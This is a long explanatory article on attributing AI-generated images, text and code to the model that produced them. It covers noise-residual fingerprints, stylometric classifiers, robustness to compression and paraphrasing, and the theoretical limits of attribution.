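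That is a useful screening test for the price, but an error rate of one in fourteen is far too high to support an accusation by itself. The genuine trials were also rather easy, because both halves came through the same mix of providers over the same period. When Bruckner compared the same model at two different providers, the median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. In ten of the 34 same-model pairs, the two deployments were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Some of those providers may have substituted another model, but the distance cannot distinguish substitution from heavier rounding, an update or different software.

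By contrast, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen model, about the distance expected between two samples from a single model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no accusation. The result is good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, but it would not show which company's service had produced a particular text, because both models would leave the same marks.

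The method also leaves out some important services, because Bruckner excluded models that always reason in hidden text before they answer. With these models, the visible word is not a direct sample from the model. The test needs a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison, and the tester has to renew the reference when the developer updates the weights.

The most important limit of a live test, such as asking a model for thirty random numbers, is that it can't be run on a forged letter. If investigators suspect that a certain website produced the letter, they can use a live test to help find out which model the website runs today. They still have to compare the letter with text from that model, and if the operator has changed the weights since the letter was written, today's answers may come from a different model than the one that wrote it.

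## Comparing an image with a generator's known output

Suppose that a widely shared photograph of a flooded railway station is fake and carries no watermark, and that investigators suspect a particular image generator. If they have access to the generator, they can easily produce samples and compare them with the photograph, much as examiners test-fire a seized pistol and compare the bullets. Comparing pictures is harder than comparing bullets because pictures have subjects. One generator can produce pictures of both a station and a cat, and different generators can produce pictures of the same station. Investigators therefore need a trace that stays the same when the subject changes.

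### From reference images to a score

The basic method comes from camera forensics. The light-sensitive elements in a camera's sensor differ slightly, so some pixels are always a little too bright or too dark. This leaves a pattern in every photograph from that camera, far too faint to see, which researchers were using to examine digital photographs by 2006. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, describe a generator's fingerprint as the counterpart of this sensor noise. Fei, Dai and colleagues (AAAI 2026), in *One for All*, credit Marra and colleagues with finding the first such fingerprints in 2019, in images from GANs.

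The method has five steps:

1. Collect N reference images from the suspected generator, all of the same size.
2. Pass each image x through a denoising filter D, which keeps the visible content and smooths away the fine grain.
3. Subtract the smoothed image from the original, which leaves the noise residual, x − D(x).
4. Average the residuals pixel by pixel to get the fingerprint F.
5. Compute the residual of the questioned image and measure its correlation with F.

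The formula for the fingerprint is therefore:

F = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − D(xᵢ)), summed over the reference images i = 1 to N

Averaging works because each residual mixes the generator's pattern with leftovers of the content, such as sharp edges that the filter failed to remove. The leftovers differ from picture to picture and largely cancel out, while the pattern stays. If the leftovers are independent, averaging N residuals divides their size by the square root of N. For example, if the pattern shifts a typical pixel by half a brightness level and the leftovers shift it by five, averaging 100 residuals shrinks the leftovers to half a level, and averaging 2,500 shrinks them to a tenth of a level.

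Investigators have only one questioned image, so they can't average it with others. In this example, the image's correlation with F will be about 0.1 even if the generator made it. That is still a strong result if the image has a million pixels, since unrelated noise would almost never have a correlation as high as 0.01.

Researchers studying GANs soon moved from plain averages to neural networks that learned which features to compare, as Yu and colleagues did in their experiments on generators with different seeds. Others looked for the traces in an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, so a pattern that repeats every few pixels shows up as a bright spot. The images don't have to line up exactly, as they would for averaging, because the strength of each wave doesn't depend on where in the image the pattern starts.

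Fei and colleagues denoise the image, take the Fourier transform of the residual, and use a network to reduce the result to a short list of numbers. A second, smaller network compares the lists from two images and scores how likely it is that the same generator made both.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, suppress content more crudely, using the last three binary digits of each colour value. A computer stores each value as an eight-digit binary number, and the last three digits barely affect what a person sees. Their method, LIDA, sets a value to zero if all three digits are zero, and to the maximum otherwise. A value of 200 (11001000) becomes 0, while 203 (11001011) becomes 255. This removes most of the scene and leaves a speckled texture.

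Livne and colleagues cut the unfiltered image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, too small to show much of the scene. They train a compact network to identify the generator from each square, then average the scores for all the squares. When they replaced the raw pixels with the output of CLIP, a general-purpose network that links pictures with captions, accuracy in a small test fell from 91.3% to 55.6%. Networks trained to recognise what a picture shows seem to discard much of the generator's trace.

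### Which parts of a generator leave the traces

Most generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages. This enlargement, called upsampling, can leave a regular pattern. For instance, if a network doubles the width and height of a grid by copying each value into a two-by-two block, it creates a pattern that repeats every two pixels and that later layers may not fully remove.

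Fei and colleagues provide good evidence that a decoder's structure alone leaves a usable trace. They built a decoder and randomly changed its components for every use, choosing among four upsampling methods and various other options, with more than 1.6 trillion possible combinations. They passed real photographs through it and trained their network to recognise which ones had gone through the same version. The network could tell many real generators apart, even though it never saw an image from one during training.

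Training also leaves traces in a generator's images. Fei and colleagues compared versions of the GANs StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 trained on human faces or on animals. They report the AUC, the chance that a random image from the target generator scores higher than a random image from another source, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC was between 87% and nearly 100% when the two generators had different architectures, and between 72% and 93% when they had the same architecture but different training images. The weights therefore mattered too, though usually less than the architecture.

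If a generator works on compressed pictures, investigators with a copy of its autoencoder can test a questioned picture against it directly. In *DNA*, Wang and colleagues compress and restore the picture twice. If that autoencoder's decoder made the picture, the two passes change it by similar amounts, because it is already the kind of picture the decoder produces. A picture from elsewhere changes a lot on the first pass and much less on the second. The ratio of the first change to the second is therefore near 1 for the right generator family and much larger for others. The first change alone is a poor guide because a busy street is harder to restore than a clear sky, whichever generator made it.

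To choose among variants that have the same autoencoder, the method adds known random noise to the compressed image and has each variant's backbone predict the noise-related target it was trained on. The true source should make the smallest error. In a test with 24 models from six families, plus images from sources outside the candidate list, the whole procedure was right 89.11% of the time. It needs the weights of every candidate, which rules out most commercial services. It also assumes that the candidate list includes every variant within a family, so it may attribute an image from a missing variant to another in the same family.

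The backbone also leaves traces in the finished pixels. In one of Livne and colleagues' tests, about ten of the 25 generators share an autoencoder. The program still identified the right generator for 98.9% of images, which it could not have done from the decoder's traces alone.

Livne and colleagues then tested which details in the image carry the trace. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when they removed the coarser half of the frequency range and to 13.8% when they removed the finer half. They also added fine detail from one generator's picture to a real photograph, a plain grey field or a picture from another generator. The more strongly they added it, the more often the program attributed the result to the generator that supplied the detail. The effect was weaker but still present when they shuffled the detail in blocks of eight pixels. For this program, the fingerprint is therefore mostly a fine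 local texture, a fair counterpart of the striae on a bullet.

Coarser features can identify a generator too. In *Guess the Unified Model*, Cekinmez, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) studied seven unified models, which handle both language and images in one system. In their main experiment, they gave five of these models the same prompts, shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained a classifier on 25,000 pictures per model. It identified the right model 99.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, although the shrinking must have destroyed much of the fine texture. When retrained and tested on altered pictures, the classifier still reached 83.2% on maps showing only how far objects were from the viewer, 79.2% on pictures divided into segments, and 72.7% on pictures whose pixels had been shuffled at random, which preserves only the colours.

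These models therefore differ in composition, shapes and colours as well as in texture. An investigator should probably give the first three less weight than texture, because a user can ask almost any generator for muted colours or an empty background but has much less control over texture.

### Choosing from a list and testing one suspect

Livne and colleagues' 98.9% and Cekinmez and colleagues' 99.9% both come from closed-set tests, in which the true source is always on the list of candidates. Livne and colleagues got 95.0% in a harder, more realistic closed-set test of 27 generators, some of them commercial services whose weights are secret. The pictures in that test came from the internet, with varied prompts, sizes and settings.

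Even this seems to require a specialised program. Cekinmez and colleagues asked two general-purpose models to choose among the five unified models. GPT-5.4 was right 28.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash 21.4%. With one to five example pictures per candidate, accuracy levelled off at around 50%. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

Open-set rejection lets an attribution program answer "none of these". Livne and colleagues trained their program on 17 of the 27 generators, tested it on pictures from the other ten, and repeated this with five different splits. With a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of pictures from listed generators, the program rejected 99% of pictures from the unlisted Imagen 4, but only 3% each from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6 when they were unlisted. The Midjourney 6 result may be partly explained by the presence of Midjourney 7 on the list. An investigator would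 have received a confident but wrong attribution for most DALL·E 3 pictures.

Rejection also doesn't help the investigator when the suspected generator is not on the list. "None of these" would be the correct answer for the picture of the station, but it would not show whether the suspected generator made the picture. To test that generator, the investigator would have to add it to the list and retrain at least part of the program.

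One-to-one verification instead tests whether a particular generator made a particular picture. The program learns in advance how to compare images in general, so investigators can test a generator it has never seen if they have reference images from that generator. Fei and colleagues used 100 reference images from each target, scored the questioned picture against each one, and averaged the scores. They compared each target with one other generator at a time. The average AUC was 94.05% on a collection of ten generators and 83.05% on a second collection of nine, which included Midjourney and several versions of Stable Diffusion.

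The results behind the second average differ widely. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUC was 76.41%, but it varied widely depending on the generator it was compared with. The alternatives included version 1.4 and Wukong, a generator that Livne and colleagues' program also confused with both Stable Diffusion versions, so closely related generators probably account for much of the variation.

Only verification resembles comparing a bullet with a suspect gun. The examiner hasn't trained on that particular gun, doesn't have to compare it with other guns, and can conclude that it didn't fire the bullet without identifying the gun that did. A closed-set classifier chooses from a fixed list of generators, so its answer can change when someone adds another generator to the list.

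Even a test of one suspected generator benefits from knowledge of other sources. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SpCon for this kind of test. Like *DNA*, SpCon passes the picture through the suspected generator's autoencoder twice. It measures the energy of the change made by each pass, in 16 bands of detail for each of the three colour channels. It then subtracts the logarithm of the second energy from the logarithm of the first. If the energy in the finest red detail falls from 8 to 2, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. The resulting 48 numbers preserve information that a single ratio would lose.

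SpCon can score these numbers in three ways. The first measures how well they fit 100 reference images from the suspected generator. The other two also subtract how well they fit images from other sources, which are either outsiders, such as real photographs and an unrelated generator, or the actual rival candidates. The AUC, averaged over seven target generators and 35 kinds of image processing, was 87.9% with references from the suspected generator alone, 94.0% with outsiders added, and 96.5% with the rival candidates added instead.

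AFTE's theory of identification also requires a comparison with known non-matches, which references from the suspect alone can't provide. Because SpCon relies on the autoencoder, though, a high score points to the family of generators that share it, unless the suspect is the only member.

LIDA, the retrieval method, compares an image with a small registered database of images from each generator and returns the label of the closest one. Adding a generator takes only a few images and a brief adjustment of the network, and investigators can inspect the images that produced the match. But its accuracy is low. With ten images per generator, LIDA was right 54.0% of the time on a collection of eight generators and real photographs, where guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. On another collection with ten groups of generators and real photographs, it reached 62.3%.

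When the researchers merged the first collection into four broad groups (real photographs, GANs, Midjourney and other diffusion models), accuracy rose to 88.7%. In firearms terms, LIDA identifies class characteristics fairly well but is much weaker at telling one source from another. Livne and colleagues retested it on their own two collections and measured accuracies of 24.0% among 25 generators and 17.7% among 27. LIDA always finds a closest image, so without a further check it has the same weakness as any closed-set method.

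### Choosing the reference images

The number of reference images that investigators need depends on how much the program has already been trained on images from other generators. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images from 30 generators and then gave it ten images from each of several new ones. Cekinmez and colleagues began without any prior training on other generators.

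| Study | Reference images per generator | Possible answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cekinmez and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 36% |
| Cekinmez and colleagues | 3,000 | 5 | 93.9% |
| Cekinmez and colleagues | 25,000 | 5 | 99.9% |
| Livne and colleagues | 8 | 25 | about 64% |
| Livne and colleagues | 750 | 25 | 98.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 75.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 10 | 15 | 53.5% |

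Livne and colleagues probably needed fewer images than Cekinmez and colleagues because they kept the original resolution and cut each image into many squares. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image gives 256 training samples. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose quickly up to ten images per generator and slowly after that. SpCon stopped improving at 60 to 80 images. A hundred images is therefore a sensible minimum for these verification methods if the suspected generator is available. If it has been withdrawn, investigators may have only the few authenticated images that survive, and should expect many more mistakes.

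The prompts matter because a program can learn to separate images by subject instead of by source. Fei and colleagues found that CLIP perfectly distinguished images made by a StyleGAN2 trained on animals from those made by one trained on faces, because the subjects differed. When both sets showed faces, one from a StyleGAN2 and the other from a StyleGAN3, its AUC was 30.48%, worse than guessing. An investigator who compared landscapes from one generator with portraits from another could get a similarly high score that reflected only the difference in subject.

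In a second experiment, Cekinmez and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 pictures of vehicles from each of the seven unified models, then tested it on both vehicles and a different subject. It identified the correct model for 64.1% of new vehicle pictures but only 24.4% of food and drink pictures, where guessing gives 14.3%. Training on food and testing on vehicles gave 39.1%. Some of the trace carries over between subjects, but much of what the classifier learned does not. For the flooded station, investigators should therefore give every generator in the comparison the same prompts describing stations, floods and crowds.

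The language of the prompt may matter for some models. Cekinmez and colleagues trained classifiers to identify, from the image alone, which of five languages the prompt was written in. Accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing for Gemini, GPT and two of the open models, but much higher for Janus (52.9%) and Show-o2 (54.0%). Janus often produced unrelated scenery, such as a tower or a mountain, for Japanese and Turkish prompts. The experiment didn't measure whether changing the language makes attribution less accurate, but if the suspected generator is a model like Janus, it would be prudent to include prompts in the language the forger probably used.

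The effect of generation settings is less well understood. Livne and colleagues used only one configuration for each of the 25 generators in their collection, so they can't tell how much of the fingerprint comes from the weights and how much from settings such as the number of denoising steps or the numerical precision. Until someone separates these effects, investigators who don't know which settings the forger used should vary them when making reference images.

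Finally, the references should go through the same processing as the questioned picture. If the station photograph arrived through Telegram, investigators should send the references through it too. Otherwise, a difference may come from the app's compression rather than the generator. They should also avoid shrinking images to fit the program. Wu and colleagues' network examines a shrunken copy of the whole picture together with a full-resolution crop, and removing either one made it clearly less accurate.

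### Compression, resizing and screenshots

Pictures found online have usually been processed. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, which is where Livne and colleagues' program found most of the trace. They therefore trained another version on a mixture of clean images and images that they had compressed, blurred or resized. This version scored 98.0% on clean images, compared with 98.9% for the original, and remained accurate on moderately damaged ones. Heavy blur was the hardest condition. The new version had learned to use coarser texture, so when they removed the finer half of the frequency range, it was still right 83.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the original.

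Cekinmez and colleagues report similar resilience. Their classifier reached 98.7% on heavily blurred pictures and 85.2% on pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. But they damaged the training pictures in the same way as the test pictures. Their results show that a damaged picture still contains enough information to identify its source, but a classifier trained on clean pictures could do much worse. Wu and colleagues' network, for example, handled blur up to the strength used in its training, but its performance declined noticeably beyond that.

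SpCon gives the most detailed measurements for testing a single suspected generator. Some of its reference images were moderately processed, but none had the exact treatments below. The figures are AUCs averaged over seven generators.

| Processing of the questioned picture | With outside sources for comparison | With the rival generators for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Light JPEG compression (quality 90) | 96.0% | 99.1% |
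| Stronger JPEG compression (quality 60) | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Width and height reduced to five-eighths | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Cropped to seven-eighths of width and height | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Cropped to five-eighths of width and height | 64.4% | 75.4% |
| Sent through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook (average) | 93.7% | 97.3% |

Cropping does the most damage. It leaves the remaining pixels untouched, but SpCon first scales every picture to the autoencoder's resolution, and enlarging a cropped one probably disturbs the trace. A method that works on small squares at the original resolution should be affected less.

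People can also deliberately remove or disguise such traces, and tests with ordinary compression and resizing do not reliably predict how well a method would withstand such attempts.

A screenshot may combine several kinds of processing, because the screen rescales the picture, the user crops it and an app compresses the result. The closest evidence is from Wang, Yang and colleagues, who tested images after several operations in a row. Against the rival generators, SpCon's AUC was 98.4% after one operation, 86.3% after two and 64.3% after three. If the station photograph is a screenshot of a screenshot, the program will still produce a score, but it may be little better than a guess. A firearms examiner could call a bullet in that condition unsuitable and stop the examination.

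## Comparing a text with a language model's known output

Suppose the forged letter to the newspaper carries no watermark, and investigators have narrowed its source to a few chatbots. They can ask each chatbot for similar letters and compare these with the forgery, just as they would compare the station photograph with a generator's images. But they have much less to measure in a letter. A 300-word letter has about 2,000 characters, whereas an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million colour values. Text also has no fine detail beneath its visible content, so any trace of the model has to be in the words, punctuation and layout.

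A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from possible tokens with different probabilities. Two models with different training will give slightly different probabilities to "such as" and "for example" in the same place. One such choice is almost no evidence of which model wrote a text, but a letter contains hundreds of them, and together they can be stronger evidence.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, compared five chatbots and found differences in wording, formatting and structure. ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall". Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "according to" and "based on", and used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four. ChatGPT tended to add headings and put the key point of each numbered item in bold, while Claude mostly used plain lists. ChatGPT usually opened with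 background and went into detail, whereas Claude began with a direct statement and kept to the essentials.

People have trouble using these habits to tell models apart. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, compared with 50% for guessing. They had not trained for years as firearms examiners do, but their program did so much better that measurement is the natural place to start.

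### From word pairs to a score

A simple program can compare texts by counting pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose investigators have a forged letter and three candidate models. They collect letters from each model, count how often certain pairs occur per 100,000 pairs, and then count the same pairs in the forged letter.

| Word pair | Model A | Model B | Model C | Times in the forged letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
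| "such as" | 160 | 40 | 80 | 3 |
| "according to" | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| "it is" | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

The program turns these counts into a score in three steps:

1. For each pair, divide each model's rate by the lowest rate among the candidates. For "such as", this gives 4 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.
2. Take the logarithm to base 2, which turns each doubling into one point. "Such as" is now worth 2 points to A, 0 to B and 1 to C.
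3. Multiply the points by the number of times the pair occurs in the letter, and add up the results for each model.

As a formula, with n(w) for the number of times the pair w occurs in the letter and r(w, m) for its rate in model m's reference letters:

score(m) = Σ n(w) × log₂( r(w, m) / lowest rate of w )

Model A scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. Model B scores 2, all from "according to", and model C scores 3. "It is" adds nothing because all three models use it equally often. Each point represents a factor of two, so these pairs are 8 times as probable if A wrote the letter as if C did, and 16 times as probable as if B did. If one of the three models wrote the letter, and all three were equally likely sources before the comparison, the probability that it was A is 64/76, or 84%.

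That figure is too high, because the calculation treats every pair as independent evidence. A letter that lists many examples will repeat "such as" whichever model wrote it. The figure also depends on the list of candidates. If an unlisted model D wrote the letter and uses "such as" often, like A, the program will still report 84% for A.

Real programs use thousands of words and pairs. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith et al., 2025) ranks words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a word occurs with a given model than it would if the two were unrelated. In the example, the average rate of "such as" is about 93, so its value for model A is log₂(160/93), or about 0.78. Sun and colleagues' simplest classifier gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, then learns from the reference samples how much each word or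 pair should count for each model. It chose correctly among the five chatbots 85.5% of the time.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) applies the same logic to whole texts. Its method, ATLAS, learns how each family of models writes, then calculates how probable the questioned text would be for each family. The paper takes this approach because existing methods often become much less accurate on unfamiliar subjects and on later versions of the same models.

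### Five chatbots and 97.1% accuracy

For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They adapted a language model to identify which of the five models wrote a text, training it on 10,000 responses per model and testing it on the remaining 1,000. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

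They then altered the responses to find out which features mattered.

| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The whole response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters only, in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all other text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
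| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

(In the comparison with rewritten text, the paper gives 97.8% for the original responses instead of 97.1%, which is probably a misprint.)

Word choice clearly carries most of the information, since the classifier's accuracy fell by only about six points when the words were shuffled. The classifier could identify the model from formatting alone nearly three-quarters of the time, but much of this information must overlap with the wording, because removing the formatting and punctuation lowered its accuracy by only two points.

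Sun and colleagues conclude from the rewritten responses that models' responses also differ in content. The paraphrases are weak evidence for this because they can keep the order of the points, the layout and many of the original words. The translations are better evidence because they keep hardly any English words.

Image captions support the same conclusion. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four models describe the same pictures, and a classifier identified the model from the caption 99.5% of the time. When they reduced the captions of three models to keywords, a classifier was still right 92.9% of the time, so the models differed in which details they mentioned.

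The researchers also gave these three models' full captions to image generators and tried to identify from each picture which model had written its caption. Even with the best generator, they were right only 49.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The photograph of the flooded station would therefore reveal little about any chatbot that helped write its prompt.

Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of alteration, as Cekinmez and colleagues did for damaged pictures. A classifier trained only on unaltered responses could do much worse on altered ones. An investigator who suspects that the forger used a paraphrasing tool should therefore run the reference letters through the same tool.

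The five models date from 2024, but newer services are also easy to tell apart. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Żatuchin collected answers to questions about brands and companies from five services, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. A classifier based on short runs of letters and punctuation identified the service correctly 97.84% of the time from only the first 800 characters of each answer. Hiding brand names and capitalised words made almost no difference. A second classifier, which used no words, only 24 statistics such as the share of lines in lists and the average sentence length, reached 95.79%. Some of that accuracy came from how Żatuchin collected the answers, because only some of the prompts asked for sources, and citations affect the layout.

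### Shortened, reformatted and paraphrased text

Someone may cut the letter's opening, strip its formatting and reword parts of it before it reaches a newspaper. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such changes one step at a time. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to eight models, each from a different family, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and repeated the experiment with the prompts translated into Persian and Chinese. Their classifier combined counts of layout features, grammatical patterns, words and short runs of letters with a numerical summary of each answer's meaning. With eight models, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

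| Version of the answer | English | Persian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Up to 15 words cut from each end | 76.1% | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| Also without formatting | 71.9% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Also without capitals, punctuation, symbols or emojis | 67.0% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| About a third of the original's sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| Whole original paraphrased | 71.9% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
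| Whole original paraphrased, then cut and stripped as above | 55.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

Accuracy on the original English answers is well below Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, probably because the test used more candidate models, a simpler classifier and only about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000.

Layout is the easiest trace to remove. The accuracy of a classifier that used only layout, length, punctuation and repetition fell from 52.4% on the original English answers to 25.6% after all the cutting and stripping. The accuracy of one that used words and runs of letters fell only from 80.1% to 67.8%. Even after the harshest treatment, the combined classifier was right more than four times as often as guessing. But it got about 44% of the English answers wrong, so an investigator could not safely rely on it to attribute a single letter.

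### Length, prompt, topic and language

Longer texts are easier to attribute because they contain more choices, but Sun and colleagues' classifier gained little beyond the first 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. It was right about half the time from the first token alone, because chatbots often begin with characteristic words such as "Certainly". Such an opening would rarely help with a forged letter, because few letters begin like that and a forger could easily delete the word.

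Modarres and colleagues tested short extracts from paraphrased and stripped answers. Attribution was correct about 22% of the time with fifty words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with fifty from the end, and about 50% with the full text. The ending was also the most useful part at every other length they tried, so investigators should be especially wary of an extract without the ending.

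The prompt matters most when it leaves the model little to decide. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on other collections of prompts and tested it on five kinds of task, the results varied widely:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

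If the forger wrote a draft and asked a chatbot to polish it, the letter belongs in the last row. Accuracy can also differ widely between models, which an average doesn't show. When the task was to combine notes, the classifier recognised all 40 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 but only six of the 40 from GPT-4.1. An attribution to Claude is still not necessarily reliable, because the classifier may also have assigned many of the other models' answers to Claude.

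Simple instructions about style have a smaller effect. When Sun and colleagues asked four open-weight models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without formatting reduced it to 91.4%. The sampling method hardly affected the text in ways their classifier could detect. It could tell apart two methods of choosing tokens from the same model at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Investigators therefore probably don't need to know the forger's exact temperature setting.

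Attribution is usually less accurate when the topic changes. Sun and colleagues trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another, and were right between 88.3% and 99.1% of the time. To distinguish GPT-5.2 from Gemini 3 Flash, Żatuchin trained on gift recommendations and tested on questions about leading companies, then did the reverse. Average accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. As with images, the reference texts should be on the same subject as the forgery.

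A change of language reduces accuracy far more. Persian and Chinese texts were no harder to attribute than English ones when the references were in the same language. But when Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier in one language and tested it in another, average accuracy fell to 33.4%, and a classifier trained on Persian correctly attributed only 19.7% of English answers. For these tests, they had to leave out counts of words and letters, which are useless across different scripts. Investigators therefore need references in the same language as the text they are examining.

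Modarres and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy. They took the numerical summary of each answer's meaning and subtracted the average for all eight models' answers to the same prompt, leaving only how each answer differed from the others. Average accuracy across languages rose to 53.0%. But investigators usually don't know the prompt behind a real letter, so they can't collect the other models' answers to it.

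### Attributing program code

Code seems harder to attribute than prose, because a programming language has strict rules and many tasks have a standard solution. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve 2,869 programming exercises in C, Go, Java and Python, with and without comments (notes in plain language that the computer ignores). The models produced 91,804 usable programs.

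The models' code differed in style even when they solved the same exercise. ChatGPT tended to write longer programs with short variable names, while Claude tended to use longer, more descriptive names. In Java, where programmers conventionally mark a new word inside a name with a capital letter, DeepSeek and Qwen used underscores more often than the other two.

The classifier turns a program into a list of numbers, estimates the part that different models' solutions to the same exercise have in common, and subtracts it. The test used 228 exercises that were not in the training data, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

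| Programming language | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| C | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| Go | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Java | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| Python | 85.3% | 98.2% |

The subtraction contributed little, since the same classifier without it reached 92.7% on Java without comments. The comments helped much more, especially when the programming language changed. After training on C, Go and Java, the classifier correctly classified 69.7% of Python programs without comments and 93.5% of those with them. Comments are ordinary prose, and a model's prose style can stay much the same when it switches from Java to Python.

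In mathematics and logic, attribution was less accurate on easy exercises (85.4%) than on hard ones (90.0%), probably because easy exercises leave a model less freedom, and a short standard solution looks much the same whichever model writes it. Working programmers delete comments, rename variables and run tools that standardise the layout, so code from a real project could be considerably harder to attribute than these untouched solutions.

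### The argument that attribution is impossible

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) concludes that in realistic settings, attributing text to a specific model is "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". If that is right, the 97.1% accuracy needs an explanation.

The argument uses a test E. Mark Gold devised in 1967, called identification in the limit. An observer receives an endless series of texts from one unknown model. The series must include every text the model could produce, but an opponent may choose the order and repeat texts. After each text, the observer names a model. The observer succeeds only if, for every permitted series, the answers are always right after some point.

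Cebrian and colleagues consider four cases:

| List of candidate models | What distinguishes the models | Can the observer always succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Which texts they can produce | No |
| Infinite | Also how probable each text is | No |
| Finite | Which texts they can produce | Yes |
| Finite | Also how probable each text is | Not always |

The infinite cases fail because the observer can never rule out a narrower model. If one model can write anything and, for every finite collection of texts, another can write only those texts, then a narrow model could have produced everything the observer has seen, however many texts that includes. Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning could create such narrow models. Treating a model as unable to write certain texts is a strong idealisation, because an ordinary language model gives almost every text some probability, however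 tiny.

Their new theorem concerns the last case. It states that even two known models can be impossible to tell apart under Gold's rules. In the proof, both models write only strings of the letter x, and both can produce a string of any length n. They differ in how often they do so:

| Length of string | Probability for model 1 | Probability for model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| n is odd | 3/4 × 1/2ⁿ | 5/4 × 1/2ⁿ |
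| n is even | 3/2 × 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ |

Model 1 produces strings of odd length half the time, and model 2 does so five-sixths of the time. But the opponent can present the strings from either model in order of length, starting with x, xx, xxx. The series is then the same for both models, so the observer cannot tell which one produced it.

The proof is sound, but it depends on the opponent hiding how often each string occurs. If the strings are random samples from one of the models, the models are easy to tell apart. Among 100 strings, model 1 would produce about 50 of odd length and model 2 about 83. An observer who chose model 2 whenever at least 69 strings had odd length would be wrong less than once in a thousand trials. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference over time.

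The classifiers in this section rely on the frequencies that the opponent hides. ChatGPT and Claude can both write "according to", but one writes it more often. A single letter contains many such choices, so it can provide useful evidence even though it would count as one item in the series in Gold's test.

The theorem and the high accuracies therefore don't conflict. The theorem shows that no method can guarantee the right answer for every possible selection of texts, while the experiments measure how often a method is right about ordinary output from a short list of models. The theorem about two known models is itself a closed-set result, so the distinction between open and closed sets doesn't fully explain the difference. In that case, the difference depends on whether the texts are a fair sample. If a forger generates 200 letters and sends the least typical one, that letter is not a fair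 sample, and accuracy measured on ordinary answers would overstate the method's reliability.

### More possible sources than anyone can test

The infinite cases correspond to the open-set problem, and there Cebrian and colleagues have a stronger practical point. They estimate how many sources a text could have by assuming that someone could fine-tune every open model on any one available dataset. With C closed models, O open models and D datasets, the number of possible sources is:

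N = C + O × (1 + D)

A public catalogue listed 359 language models and 112 datasets in January 2025. One estimate based on this catalogue is that there were more than 30,000 possible sources, a number that had doubled about every six months since 2019. The total is about a million if developers can combine up to two datasets, and approaches ten million if they can combine up to three.

Most of these possible combinations probably don't exist. Many would also write so much like their base model that an investigator could still name the right family. The count matters more for an investigator who wants to name one particular fine-tuned product, because nobody can collect reference samples from an unpublished model.

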